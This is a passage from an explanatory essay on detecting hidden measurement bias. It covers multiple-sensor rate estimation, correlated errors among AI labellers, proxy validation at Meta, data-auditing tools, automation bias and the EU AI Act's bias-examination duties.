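In world two, suppose the hospital adds a second sensor that catches half of all cases and also gives no false alarms. It records the disease in 15% of the second group. If the sensors' misses are unrelated, the two sensors detect the same cases in 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%, of the group. The hospital knows only the first sensor's 18%, the second sensor's 15% and the 9% overlap, but it can use the overlap to work out how much each sensor misses. The first sensor found 9 of every 15 cases that the second one caught, so it catches 60% of cases, and the true rate is 18% ÷ 0.6, or 30%. In world one, the second sensor would record 10% and the overlap would still be 9%, so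 the first sensor would catch 90% of cases and the true rate would be 18% ÷ 0.9, or 20%.

If measures can give false alarms, two aren't enough to work out the true rate. There are five unknowns, which are the true rate and each measure's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Two measures give four possible combinations of yes and no, but only three independent figures, because the four percentages add up to 100%. Three measures have seven unknowns and supply seven independent figures, so researchers can usually solve for all the unknowns. They also have to assume that at least one measure gives a positive result more often for real cases than for others, or the solution could swap "ill" and "healthy".

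The calculation depends on the two sensors' errors being unrelated. Suppose the second sensor uses the same kind of light as the first and has trouble with the same patients. It still detects half of all cases, but only ones that the first sensor also detects. The overlap is now 15%, and the formula gives 18% × 15% ÷ 15%, or 18%. This matches the first sensor's figure, so the hospital becomes more confident in an estimate well below the true rate of 30%.

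Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, relax this assumption for AI models that label text. The models' errors may be related, as long as researchers have recorded the cause and can adjust for it. If long documents confuse every model, for example, researchers can compare documents of similar length. The method still fails when the errors share a cause that nobody recorded. Language models may have learned from much of the same text or received the same prompt, and recent studies cited by Egami and Shin found that the models' errors are related.

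One suggestion is to use models from different families, give them randomly chosen prompts and add a fourth model, which makes it possible to test whether the errors look independent. This test can still miss a bias that all the measures share. Suppose researchers measure health need using bills, diagnoses and prescriptions, which all depend on reaching a doctor. The three may fit together perfectly as measures of *treated* illness. The calculation finds whatever the measures have in common, and researchers still have to argue that this is what they set out to measure.

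A second measure that the suspected bias can't affect can help reveal that bias. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) consider records of damage from natural disasters. A county with few inspectors may report smaller losses than one with many, even if the damage is the same. Readings from physical sensors don't depend on the number of inspectors, so the researchers use measures like these to estimate how severe each event was. They then compare the losses reported after similar events and treat the remaining systematic difference as reporting bias.

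In their model, reported loss equals true loss plus *α* wherever the bias is present. Suppose two counties have equally strong storms, and one reports losses of $10 million and the other $6 million. The method would attribute the $4 million difference to reporting. But if the second county has sturdier houses, part of the difference is real, and the method would wrongly adjust losses that were reported accurately. The researchers can test the method only on artificial data, because nobody knows the true losses behind real disaster records.

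### Six attempts at Meta

Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe how Meta checks a proxy before relying on it. Their software asks four questions:

- Do the checked cases represent the population?
- Does the proxy match the truth for individual cases?
- Does it give the right total or average?
- Does the relationship hold in other experiments, places or periods?

Each kind of failure suggests a different correction, and some can be corrected only with a new proxy. The paper reports six uses at Meta, with figures slightly altered for confidentiality. In four, the company ended up with a proxy it was willing to use, and in the other two it rejected every candidate.

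One of the failures involved scams on a messaging service. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of its more than a million accounts, and 31.9% of those they reviewed were scams. But most of the reviewed accounts had come from a queue of suspicious cases. When the researchers reweighted them to resemble the whole service, the estimated scam rate fell to 3.0%. The three proxies had looked good on the reviewed accounts, but after reweighting, the best one caught only 31.6% of scams.

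Prediction-powered inference would not have corrected the estimate by itself. Applied to one of the proxies without reweighting, it gave 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted figure of 3.0%. The method had removed the proxy's average error among suspicious accounts, which differed from its error among ordinary ones. Even the reweighted figure is uncertain, because too few of the reviewed accounts resembled ordinary users. To reduce that uncertainty, Meta would need experts to review a random sample of all accounts, which is expensive when scams are rare.

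Another team at Meta built a model to estimate how experiments affected unpaid bills without waiting 60 days for the result. The model predicted individual customers poorly, but it got the direction of the effect right in 23 of 27 comparisons. Meta therefore uses it to decide whether a change helps, and waits for the real data to measure how much. A proxy can be good enough for one decision but not another, and a single accuracy score wouldn't show this.

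### Easier to audit, easier to trust

These methods, like the relabelling of the health-cost program, give some support to Kleinberg and his co-authors' claim that automated systems are easier to audit than people. Test results for an automated system also apply more widely. If 500 tests show how often a sensor misses cases in one group, the result applies to every sensor of that model used on similar patients, whereas a hospital with 500 doctors would have to test each doctor separately.

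Software can now help find hidden bias. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes G-AUDIT, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed to examine medical data before anyone trains a model on it. In a set of images, it flagged height, width and year of collection as the most likely sources of bias. A model can use such details as shortcuts. For example, cancer clinics often photograph tumours beside a ruler, so a model may learn to associate rulers with cancer.

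Ceccon and colleagues have also built measures that detect signs of bias using only the data set. These measures can find suspicious patterns with little effort, but they can't distinguish world one from world two, because the records are identical in both. They must rely on an assumption about what unbiased data would look like, and someone has to justify that assumption for each use.

A system that experts can audit may still mislead the people who use it every day. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a flight simulation a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, those participants missed it more often than people working without an aid. Some also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, an error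 by the user that is separate from any bias in the machine.

Users are least likely to correct errors caused by hidden bias, because they have to see a machine make a mistake before they lose confidence in it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who saw a forecasting program make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than they did in a person who made the same mistakes. A nurse will notice a monitor that shows an impossible number, but she has no reason to doubt one that reads two points too high for some patients.

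Field evidence from hospitals fits this but doesn't prove it. Doctors who reviewed the health-cost program's referrals removed almost none of its racial bias, but they may have lacked the information or time to do better. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on users to catch bias. Random checks against an independent measure don't require anyone to suspect a problem, but they cost money, and a company may prefer not to know whether its system is biased.

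The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, although Ceccon and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
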